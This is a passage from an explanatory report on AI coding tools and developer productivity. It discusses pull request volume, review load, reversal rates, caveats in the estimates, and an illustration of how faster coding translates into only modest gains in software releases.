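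The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality did not fall.

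The doubling is probably near the upper end of what companies achieved at the time. The company studied encouraged experiments and set no limits on AI use, and gains were small in its older code. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. Controlling strictly for changes that affected everyone in a given month lowers the estimate to 1.5-fold. He and his colleagues cite other studies that found smaller or negative effects, including about 40% more pull requests in Microsoft engineers' weeks of heaviest AI use and a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

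Some of the gain may have needed no new training data, since output rose as developers gained experience with the tools. But Anthropic released three stronger models during the study, and the company's records don't show who used which one. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the three, so the contribution of better-trained models is unknown.

*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. By the formula for partial speed-ups, making coding 2.8 times faster would increase releases by 30% if coding took up 36% of the work behind a release. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the reported range and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding.
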